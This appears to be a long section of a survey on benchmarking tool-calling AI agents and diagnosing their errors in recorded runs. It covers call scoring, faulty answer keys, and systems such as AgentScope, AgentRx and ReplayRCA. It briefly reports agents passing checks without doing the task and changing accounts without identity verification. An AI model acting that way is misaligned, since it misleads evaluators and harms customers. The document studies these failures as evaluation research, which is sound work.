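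A single pass rate also hides which error an agent makes. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the failures of three models, each trained on a different dataset, on 200 BFCL requests that need several calls:

| Training data | Output can't be parsed | Wrong number of calls | Wrong name or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 0% | 10% | 10% |
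| APIGen | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| ToolACE | 2% | 36% | 7% |

The ToolACE model had by far the highest failure rate, at 45% of requests, but the fewest failures from wrong names and values. It failed mainly by making the wrong number of calls, although those calls may also have contained wrong values.

The current version, BFCL V4, dates from July 2025 and adds multi-step web searches, according to G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's code. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on tasks from the previous version, using their own checker for the single-turn tasks. GPT-5.4 got 96.0% of the basic single-turn requests right, 77.7% of those based on real-world tools and 77.3% of the multi-turn ones. Each figure is based on 100 to 150 requests.

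### Reporting syntax and structure apart

Staged scoring can show where a call failed. Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, use it for more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. The agent has to answer with calls in Python syntax, and the scoring works as follows:

1. A text search looks for the expected tool name, whatever the format of the output.
2. A program tries to parse the call. If it can't, it records a syntax mismatch.
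3. The program passes the parsed call to a typed model, which it has built from the tool's schema with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A missing required field, a wrong type or an extra parameter counts as a structural mismatch.
4. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a model judge, compares the values with the reference call.

The judge accepted "paneer dish" where the reference had "paneer", and rejected "Maharashtra", a state, when the user had asked about the city of Mumbai. On about 400 responses, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 92.4% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 96.8% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues had less success with a model judge, which often accepted calls with slightly wrong values.

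These are the average scores on the English tasks:

| Model | Right tool | Valid structure | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 83.05% | 1.87% | 1.70% |
| KimiAudio 7B | 87.45% | 71.47% | 57.57% |
| Whisper v3 with Llama 3.3 70B | 94.69% | 81.38% | 60.64% |

Qwen2.5-Omni usually picked the right tool but then failed to write a valid call, so its low final score does not by itself show that it couldn't understand speech. Llama worked from a transcript made by the speech recogniser Whisper, and its largest loss came from wrong parameter values.

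The stages can also show what a change to the prompt affects. Jain and colleagues removed the one worked example from KimiAudio's prompt. When the model had to choose among several tools, its structure score fell from 77.65% to 59.22%. It still picked the right tool about 90% of the time, so the example had mainly taught it the format.

The published scores are less detailed than the method allows because they combine syntax and structural mismatches into one figure. A call that fails on structure also gets no credit for its values, so an agent would lose the points for a correct booking number, refund method and date because of the harmless `reason` field.

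### The final state in τ-bench

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from 2024, judges the outcome instead of the calls. A language model plays the customer, and the agent's tool calls change a small database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the reference actions would have produced. The agent can take any route to that state. The newer τ²-bench can also check what the agent told the customer.

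This method hides errors that the agent repaired. BFCL scores its multi-turn tasks in a similar way, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from a failed call in 12.3% of correct turns for GPT-5.4 and 45.0% for Qwen-3.5-9B. These figures are probably higher than in normal use, because seven of the eight models, including these two, kept making calls until they hit the step limit, at a median of 21 calls per turn. Song and colleagues also left out errors that the agent fixed.

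A repair doesn't always remove the harm. The owner of B-240 may already have received a cancellation email, and a database comparison won't detect the email unless the database records it.

Some benchmarks now count repairs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tool-Veritas, which checks the state after each turn and records whether the agent succeeded at once or after correcting a failed call. It would record the correction if an agent sent `credit card`, read the error and then sent `card`. It could still miss the cancellation and restoration of B-240 within one turn, because every call in that sequence succeeded.

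Final-state comparison can also pass an agent that hasn't done the task. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and the scoring didn't explicitly require the return. The comparison can also be too strict. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 failures they examined in BFCL's multi-turn tasks were state mismatches. In some of these, the agent had skipped a required action, but in others the final state differed from the reference only in punctuation or in fields irrelevant to the task.

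In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that deviations in calls that change the environment reduce success the most on τ-bench. Each additional deviation of this kind reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. Part of this effect follows from the scoring, since only calls that write to the database can change its final state. A mistaken search affects the score only if it leads to a wrong write or a wrong answer.

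The original τ-bench had 165 tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. It also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all *k* independent attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a pass^4 of 41% (0.8⁴). τ²-bench added phone-support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page now lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The current version is τ³-bench, released in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers. It adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching for information.

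### When the reference is wrong

All of these methods except the execution rate depend on a correct reference, and audits have found many incorrect ones. The table combines results for the airline tasks (Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page), Terminal-Bench (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), ConFETTI (Agarwal and colleagues), and two newer benchmarks, including *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), whose results come from their own developers.

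| Benchmark | Reviewed | Faulty | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 tasks | 24 (48%) | Princeton HAL also scores a clean set of 26 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | all tasks | 28 (about a third) | Repairs in version 2.1 |
| ConFETTI | 506 entries | 138 (27%) | Corrected answers and clearer requests |
| τ-Emotion-Bench | 580 tasks | 101 (17%) | Corrections before inclusion |
| VoiceAgentBench | 507 sampled entries | 11 (2%) | None reported; described as minor |

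The percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality, because each team used its own standard. In 67 of the 138 ConFETTI entries, for example, the reference was sound but the request was ambiguous. Users asked for a flight "on the 25th of December", and the reference required the year 2023, which nothing in the conversation indicated. The other 71 had wrong references. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account and the reference contained the checking account's number, so an agent could pass only by looking up the wrong account. GPT-5 chose which entries a person reviewed, so errors it missed are still there.

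Faults in τ-bench's airline tasks include wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and requests for dates that have already passed. An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and none of the others would score 52% on the original set. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists one agent at 58.8%, so that agent must have passed some of the faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores of 83.1% and 80.8% on the clean set. Sierra, which made τ-bench, has since included users' fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ³-bench.

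Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, shows that a correct reference can also go out of date. The check didn't match the instructions in 57% of its faulty tasks, and in 43% a software package, public interface or web page had changed since the benchmark's release. Some tasks had both faults.

An audit can also start from the verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs on four benchmarks and compared their judgments with the official results. The two disagreed in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

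| Benchmark | Scoring | Agent | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database and reply checks | Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 112 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
| BFCL V4 | Parsed calls and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 40 of 200 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 29 of 95 (30.5%) |

In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708 and made every expected call, but it was marked as failing because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were undeserved failures and three were undeserved passes, so the official score was about 4.5 points too low.

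These error rates come from one agent per benchmark, and another agent could run into different faults. The paper labels its τ²-bench sample "Retail" although the $708 case is an airline task, so it's not entirely clear what the sample covers. Two of its four authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper promotes Tool-Veritas as a better design. Tool-Veritas agreed with experts in 95.5% of cases, but on different tasks and mostly with different agents, so the figure doesn't show that it would have judged the same runs better.

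Replacing fixed rules with a model judge doesn't remove the problem. LiveMCPBench's judge writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. In 23 repetitions of the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between repetitions, so the judge accounts for only part of that range.

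## Finding action errors in recorded runs

A failed benchmark score doesn't show which step went wrong. An investigator has to read the trace, find the step and name the error. This is slow (the annotators for *AgentRx* spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run), so researchers have built systems in which language models do most of the reading. *Verifying the Verifiers* points out that a run can also fail because of an ambiguous request, an unreliable test or a broken environment rather than an error by the agent.

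### First mistake, decisive mistake and symptom

Suppose the customer who wants B-204 cancelled gives no booking number, and the run goes like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent searches with a needless filter, `"destination": "Paris"`, and finds nothing |
| 4 | It searches again without the filter and finds B-204 and B-240 |
| 6 | It wrongly concludes that the customer means B-240 |
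| 9 | It cancels `B-240` |
| 12 | The customer complains that the Rome trip is still booked |

The agent makes its first mistake at step 3 but repairs it at once. The mistake at step 6 makes the run fail. The agent acts on that mistake in the call at step 9, and the symptom appears at step 12. A search for the root cause would stop at step 6 and not count the bad parameter at step 9.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as containing a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged and the rest of the run unfolding correctly. The critical step is the earliest such step. Correcting either step 6 or step 9 would have made the travel run succeed, so the critical step is 6.

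Taken literally, this definition includes too many errors. If we assume the rest of the run goes correctly, correcting step 3 also leads to success, even though the agent had already recovered from that mistake. Annotators for Qi and colleagues therefore set aside errors that the agent later repaired, and those for *AgentRx* looked for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover.

The condition matters because failed runs contain many harmless mistakes. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Of the non-critical errors, the agent later repaired 61.9%, and another 6.6% were never repaired but had no effect. In one such case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

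Even with a definition, people can disagree about which step was decisive in a particular run. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and step. Bi and colleagues examined one where a web-browsing agent had to collect facts about television series. The annotators marked step 4, where the agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting anything. At steps 11 and 15, the agent was repeatedly clicking on the same page without making progress. The run ended when a content filter blocked a request. Bi and colleagues consider the repeated clicking more decisive, because an agent can still succeed after an unproductive search.

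### How AgentScope diagnoses a run

AgentScope, the system that Bi and colleagues built, splits the diagnosis into three stages:

1. Build a graph of the run. Each step becomes a node that records who acted, what they did and what the step was for. A language model fills in details that the log doesn't state, such as the purpose of a step. Edges connect steps that depend on each other.
2. Run ten checks, one for each type of failure. Each check selects the steps it needs and asks a model judge a narrow question. The system keeps every suspected failure, with its evidence.
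3. Choose one cause. A model compares the suspected failures with the whole run and picks the one that best explains the bad outcome, which may not be the earliest.

The check for an action mismatch gives the judge the purpose of the previous reasoning step, the action that step implies, the tool the agent called and the arguments. The judge answers true or false, gives a reason and picks a subtype. If the travel agent plans a card refund but sends `voucher`, the judge has enough information to detect the mismatch. But the judge reads a model's description of the plan, so it can miss the error if that description is only "process the refund", which `voucher` also fits. The check also compares the call only with the reasoning step directly before it, so it can miss a promise the agent made several steps earlier.

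The check for an invocation issue compares the call with the tool's schema and response, looking for missing parameters, wrong types, unknown tools and errors the tool returned. An ordinary validator could do most of this exactly and with almost no compute, while AgentScope makes about 17 model requests per run for it. A call with `B-240` would probably pass the check, since it fits the schema and the tool returns a success response.

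### Results on injected and natural failures

To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues took successful agent runs on web browsing, research and programming tasks and injected one failure into each. A model first judged whether a run suited a given type of failure, and people checked the results. This produced 303 failed runs, each with a known failure step and type. The baseline was a model judge given the whole run and the list of failure types in a single request.

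| Judge model | Right step: baseline | Right step: AgentScope | Right type: baseline | Right type: AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.80% | 30.03% | 20.63% | 43.56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.63% | 31.35% | 18.15% | 45.87% |

These are large gains, but AgentScope still misses the step in more than two thirds of the runs. With GPT-5.1, it named the right error type but the wrong step in at least 14.5% of runs, since its type accuracy exceeds its step accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The type scoring is also lenient, because it counts a diagnosis as right if any predicted type is correct.

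The paper breaks down AgentScope's running time by type of failure, but not its accuracy. The 46% therefore doesn't show how well the system finds action mismatches or invocation issues. The 303 runs cover ten types roughly evenly, so each type has only about 30 examples.

The great advantage of injecting failures is that the correct answer is certain, but injection also makes the problem unusually simple. Each run was going well until the researchers broke it, whereas a natural failure contains several mistakes to sort through. The injected failures also belong to the same ten types that AgentScope's checks look for.

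AgentScope's advantage mostly shrinks on the natural failures in Who&When. The table shows how often each method found the exact step without access to the correct solution. The baseline is the better of two methods from the original benchmark, reading the whole run at once or judging it step by step.

| Judge model | 126 automatically built systems: baseline | AgentScope | 58 hand-built systems: baseline | AgentScope |
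|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.67% | 28.57% | 17.24% | 22.41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.40% | 25.40% | 24.14% | 22.41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.13% | 36.51% | 15.51% | 25.86% |

AgentScope loses only one comparison here, by a single run. It compares worse under a looser standard that accepts any answer within three steps of the marked one. With GPT-5.1 on the hand-built systems, it scored 29.31%, while the step-by-step method scored 44.83%. Bi and colleagues explain that Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the decisive one and often picks a later step in the same chain of errors. This is plausible, and the television example supports it, but it doesn't explain why AgentScope improved results with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 and not with GPT-5.1.

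The looser standard is of little use on the automatically built systems because their runs average fewer than nine steps, so a guess in the middle of a run is within three steps of almost every other step.

### Checking a run against written rules

*AgentRx*, from Microsoft Research, presents a system that writes rules for what should have been true at each step, based on the tool schemas, the company's policy if there is one, and the run so far. Each rule specifies when it applies and what to test. For example, when an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirts, the system wrote a rule to recount them from the tool's response. A program or a model checks each rule, and a model judge then reads the list of violations and picks the critical step.

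The benchmark contains 170 natural failures. The table gives the share of critical steps that each method located, with GPT-5 as the default judge. The first method comes from Who&When, with its prompt changed to target the first unrecoverable failure.

| Runs | Who&When method | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 18.8% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 64.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
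| Nine mixed task domains | 32.6% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's main claim is a 75% average improvement over prior work. GPT-5 alone already did far better than the older method, so much of that improvement comes from the judge and its prompt. The gain over GPT-5 alone was 2 to 13 percentage points. It was about 4 points on the remaining 44 runs, which came from a web and file agent called Magentic-One. The Flash figure comes from a version that gives the judge a checklist of error types but no rule violations. Flash runs also have a median length of three steps, so the right step is easy to locate. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes an earlier version of the work, with 115 runs and a gain of 23.6 points over prompting alone.

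Malformed calls were the critical failure in only one of the 170 runs. The category, "Invalid invocation", covers malformed inputs, missing arguments and other schema violations. This fits the other evidence that agents often recover from an error message. A benchmark of critical failures is therefore almost useless for measuring how well a system detects malformed calls.

A real violation can mislead the judge if it is only a symptom of an earlier error. In one Magentic-One run, the agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly. A safety filter blocked the agent much later, at step 51, and the diagnostic system attributed the failure to the filter.

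### Violations in runs that succeed

A system that checks only failed runs misses errors that didn't cause a failure. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex in *Willful Disobedience*, which checks successful runs too. AgentPex extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and tool schemas, then uses GPT-5 mini to score how well each run follows them. They applied it to 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench.

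Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on the benchmark, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. In most of that model's violations (449 of 723), it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. GPT-4.1 did this 29 times, and o4-mini never did. Other violations were potentially more serious. In 11 cases, Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator, and o4-mini made account changes seven times without verifying the customer's identity.

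These are mostly breaches of the company's procedure, not plan–action disconnects. The most common breach, writing text beside a tool call, may help an investigator because the text often states what the agent is about to do ("I'll proceed with cancelling"). An agent that follows the rule against this leaves fewer visible plans in the trace.

AgentPex also checks whether argument values have a source in the conversation. All three models scored between 98 and 99 out of 100. Like tracing before execution, this check misses wrong values that have a source.

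The tool's compliance scores are only a rough guide to failure. The score for following the output rules separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.68, and a threshold of 65 caught 48% of the failures. This weak match may not be a flaw, because the tool checks for misconduct that the benchmark ignores. Checking a run costs about two cents, so a company could afford to check a large sample of its traffic.

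### AgentDebug, TRAIL and a rerun of older methods

*AgentDebug* describes a two-stage method in which a model analyses every step, then picks the critical error and writes feedback for another attempt. On the paper's own 200 failed runs, the method's step accuracy was 17% higher than the strongest baseline's, and its all-correct accuracy, which requires every part of the diagnosis to be right, was 24% higher. Its feedback improved task success by 26% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 50%. This is the best case, since ulab-uiuc describes the gain as "up to" 26%.

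Qi and colleagues reran several published systems with the same model, Qwen3-235B, on seven sets of failed runs. The table shows how often each system found the exact critical step.

| Method | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop | τ²-Bench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, one prompt | 9.0% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 42.8% | 25.7% |
| AgentDebug | 21.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
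| AgentRx | 8.0% | 26.5% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 23.1% |
| TrajDebug | 26.0% | 38.8% | 26.0% | 52.8% | 34.1% |

AgentDebug beat the single prompt on the three environments it was built for, but not on average. AgentRx did slightly worse than the prompt overall. TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' system, discards errors that the agent repaired, unless the repair used up much of the run, and then chooses among the rest. Qi and colleagues had an interest in their system winning, and a method designed around GPT-5 may do worse with another model. Still, the results suggest that an elaborate diagnostic system does not reliably beat a good prompt on unfamiliar runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.3% with one prompt.

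Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the runs. The other methods found 35% to 50% of critical steps in short runs and fewer than 15% in long ones.

In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked every error they found, not just the decisive one, in 148 programming and information-retrieval runs, for a total of 841 errors. The best model at the time, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 11% accuracy at finding them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is a poor guide to how well current models would do. But finding every error is closer to what someone measuring action-level errors needs, because a benchmark with one label per run gives no credit for finding the others.

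### Rules to find the pairs, a model to compare them

A program can do part of the log reading more reliably than a model. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* first uses pattern matching to extract each tool call and the thought that goes with it. GPT-5 then judges only whether the two agree and what kind of error occurred, so it doesn't have to search a long log or decide which error made the run fail.

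The researchers applied the method to MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight research agent, on four sets of web-search tasks. These rates, worked out from the published counts, are percentages of all steps:

| Error | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call cannot be parsed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tool does not exist | 2.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Required argument missing or invalid | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
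| Argument conflicts with the tool's function | 9.3 | 4.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 |
| Wrong tool for the subject | 1.5 | 6.9 | 26.7 | 8.4 |

Unreadable calls are rare. Invented tool names are more common, but the most common error in three of the four sets is an argument that conflicts with the tool's function. Typically, the agent sends a web address to the search engine instead of the tool that opens pages. This is a plan–action disconnect if the agent had said it would open the page, but if it had said it would search for the address, the call follows a poor plan. The category includes both cases, so its rates of 4.6% to 28.1% don't measure how often disconnect occurs.

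The last row is harder to accept. According to the set-up, the agent had only a general search tool and a tool for reading pages, so the judge may have counted it as an error when the agent didn't use a specialised tool that wasn't available.

These errors also don't predict failure across the task sets. The agent solved 63% of the GAIA tasks, though only 27.9% of its steps were free of these errors. It solved 17% of the BrowseComp tasks, where 75.1% of its steps were free of them. BrowseComp is a harder test, and the agent often recovered from a bad call by trying again.

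### Repairing the step and running the agent again

Replaying a run tests a diagnosis more directly than comparing the diagnosis with a label. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step and reruns everything after it to find the decision that caused the failure and a small repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same idea to score the models that diagnose failures.

They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which software can restore any earlier state exactly. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, names one step *t* and supplies one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. Because an agent may also succeed on a second try by luck, it gets five further attempts from the same point with its original action:

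```
causal repair = success rate with the new action
              − success rate with the original action
```

Suppose a model replaces the cancellation of B-240 at step 9 with a cancellation of B-204. If four of the five continuations succeed, and none do after the original call, the repair scores 80 points. The score subtracts the success rate after the original call because some continuations succeed without a repair. When the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

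The 62 failures averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference among the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Models can thus find a useful repair much more often than exact-match scores on other benchmarks suggest, though the tasks differ and a run may have several good places to intervene.

A failed run can be repairable at more than one step. In one run, the agent issued a customer's refunds but sent an incorrect email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and for each, four or five of the five continuations succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which worked three times out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which made the outcome worse. A benchmark that accepts only one correct step would mark either step 34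 or step 43 wrong.

The ranking also depends on how the right answer is defined. GPT-6 Astra would rank first if the right answer were the step that most other models chose, but it ranked eighth when judged by actual repairs.

Replay works only in environments that software can restore, which rules out most runs involving real emails, payments or websites. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again, so their selection removes the clearest execution slips. For example, an agent that planned a card refund but sent `voucher` because of random sampling would usually get it right the next time.

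Other studies measure whether a diagnosis helps when the agent restarts the task. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that operate a computer screen, guided reruns recovered 29.86% of failures, up from 13.89%. In Qi and colleagues' study, feedback from TrajDebug raised average success from 78.1% to 88.9%. Asking the same model to find the mistake and write advice raised it to 87.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on TrajDebug's better diagnosis. The comparison includes no reruns without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone.

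### Annotators and judges

Every accuracy figure based on labels depends on the labels being right. Annotators often agree closely. For *AgentRx*, three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. For Qi and colleagues' runs, kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks but 0.67 on long programming tasks, where the evidence is spread over about 120 steps. Qi and colleagues dropped the runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed, which removed 8.1% of the programming set, so their benchmark leaves out some of the hardest cases.

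High agreement shows that people can apply one set of instructions consistently, but those instructions may not suit every purpose. *AgentRx* includes 44 runs from Who&When, and in at least one of them its annotators chose a later step because the agent had recovered from the mistake that Who&When marked. A system can therefore score lower on one benchmark than on the other even if it analyzes the runs equally well.

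Judges may also be able to score well on existing test sets by always naming the last step as the error. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which this rule was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in those sets. The rule fails when runs are replayed, where forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step cut its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with other model judges but not with this rule.

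Model judges may also overlook the same things as the agent. In the deep-research study, GPT-5 judged runs by an agent that also ran on GPT-5. The error rates in the table above come from a different agent, so this overlap doesn't affect them. Sharma and colleagues had people check 15 of AgentPex's verdicts. All 13 reported violations were real, but only two verdicts were of compliance, so the check provides almost no evidence about what the judge missed.

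In *AgentRx*, annotators attributed a third of the retail failures to the agent lacking information it needed from the user. Agents often fail to detect that they should ask for more information. The judge, a stronger model that read the finished runs and was given the rule violations, never identified this cause correctly either. The category may be hard to distinguish from similar ones, but a company that relied on this judge would have concluded that its agent never needed to ask more questions.

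Evidence from outside the models can expose such gaps. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's complaint and works back through the steps that could have led to it, without running the agent again. In the travel example, the complaint "my Rome trip is still booked" would point to the cancellation of B-240, which passed every schema check and matched the agent's plan. A model still has to judge which proposed repair would have helped.
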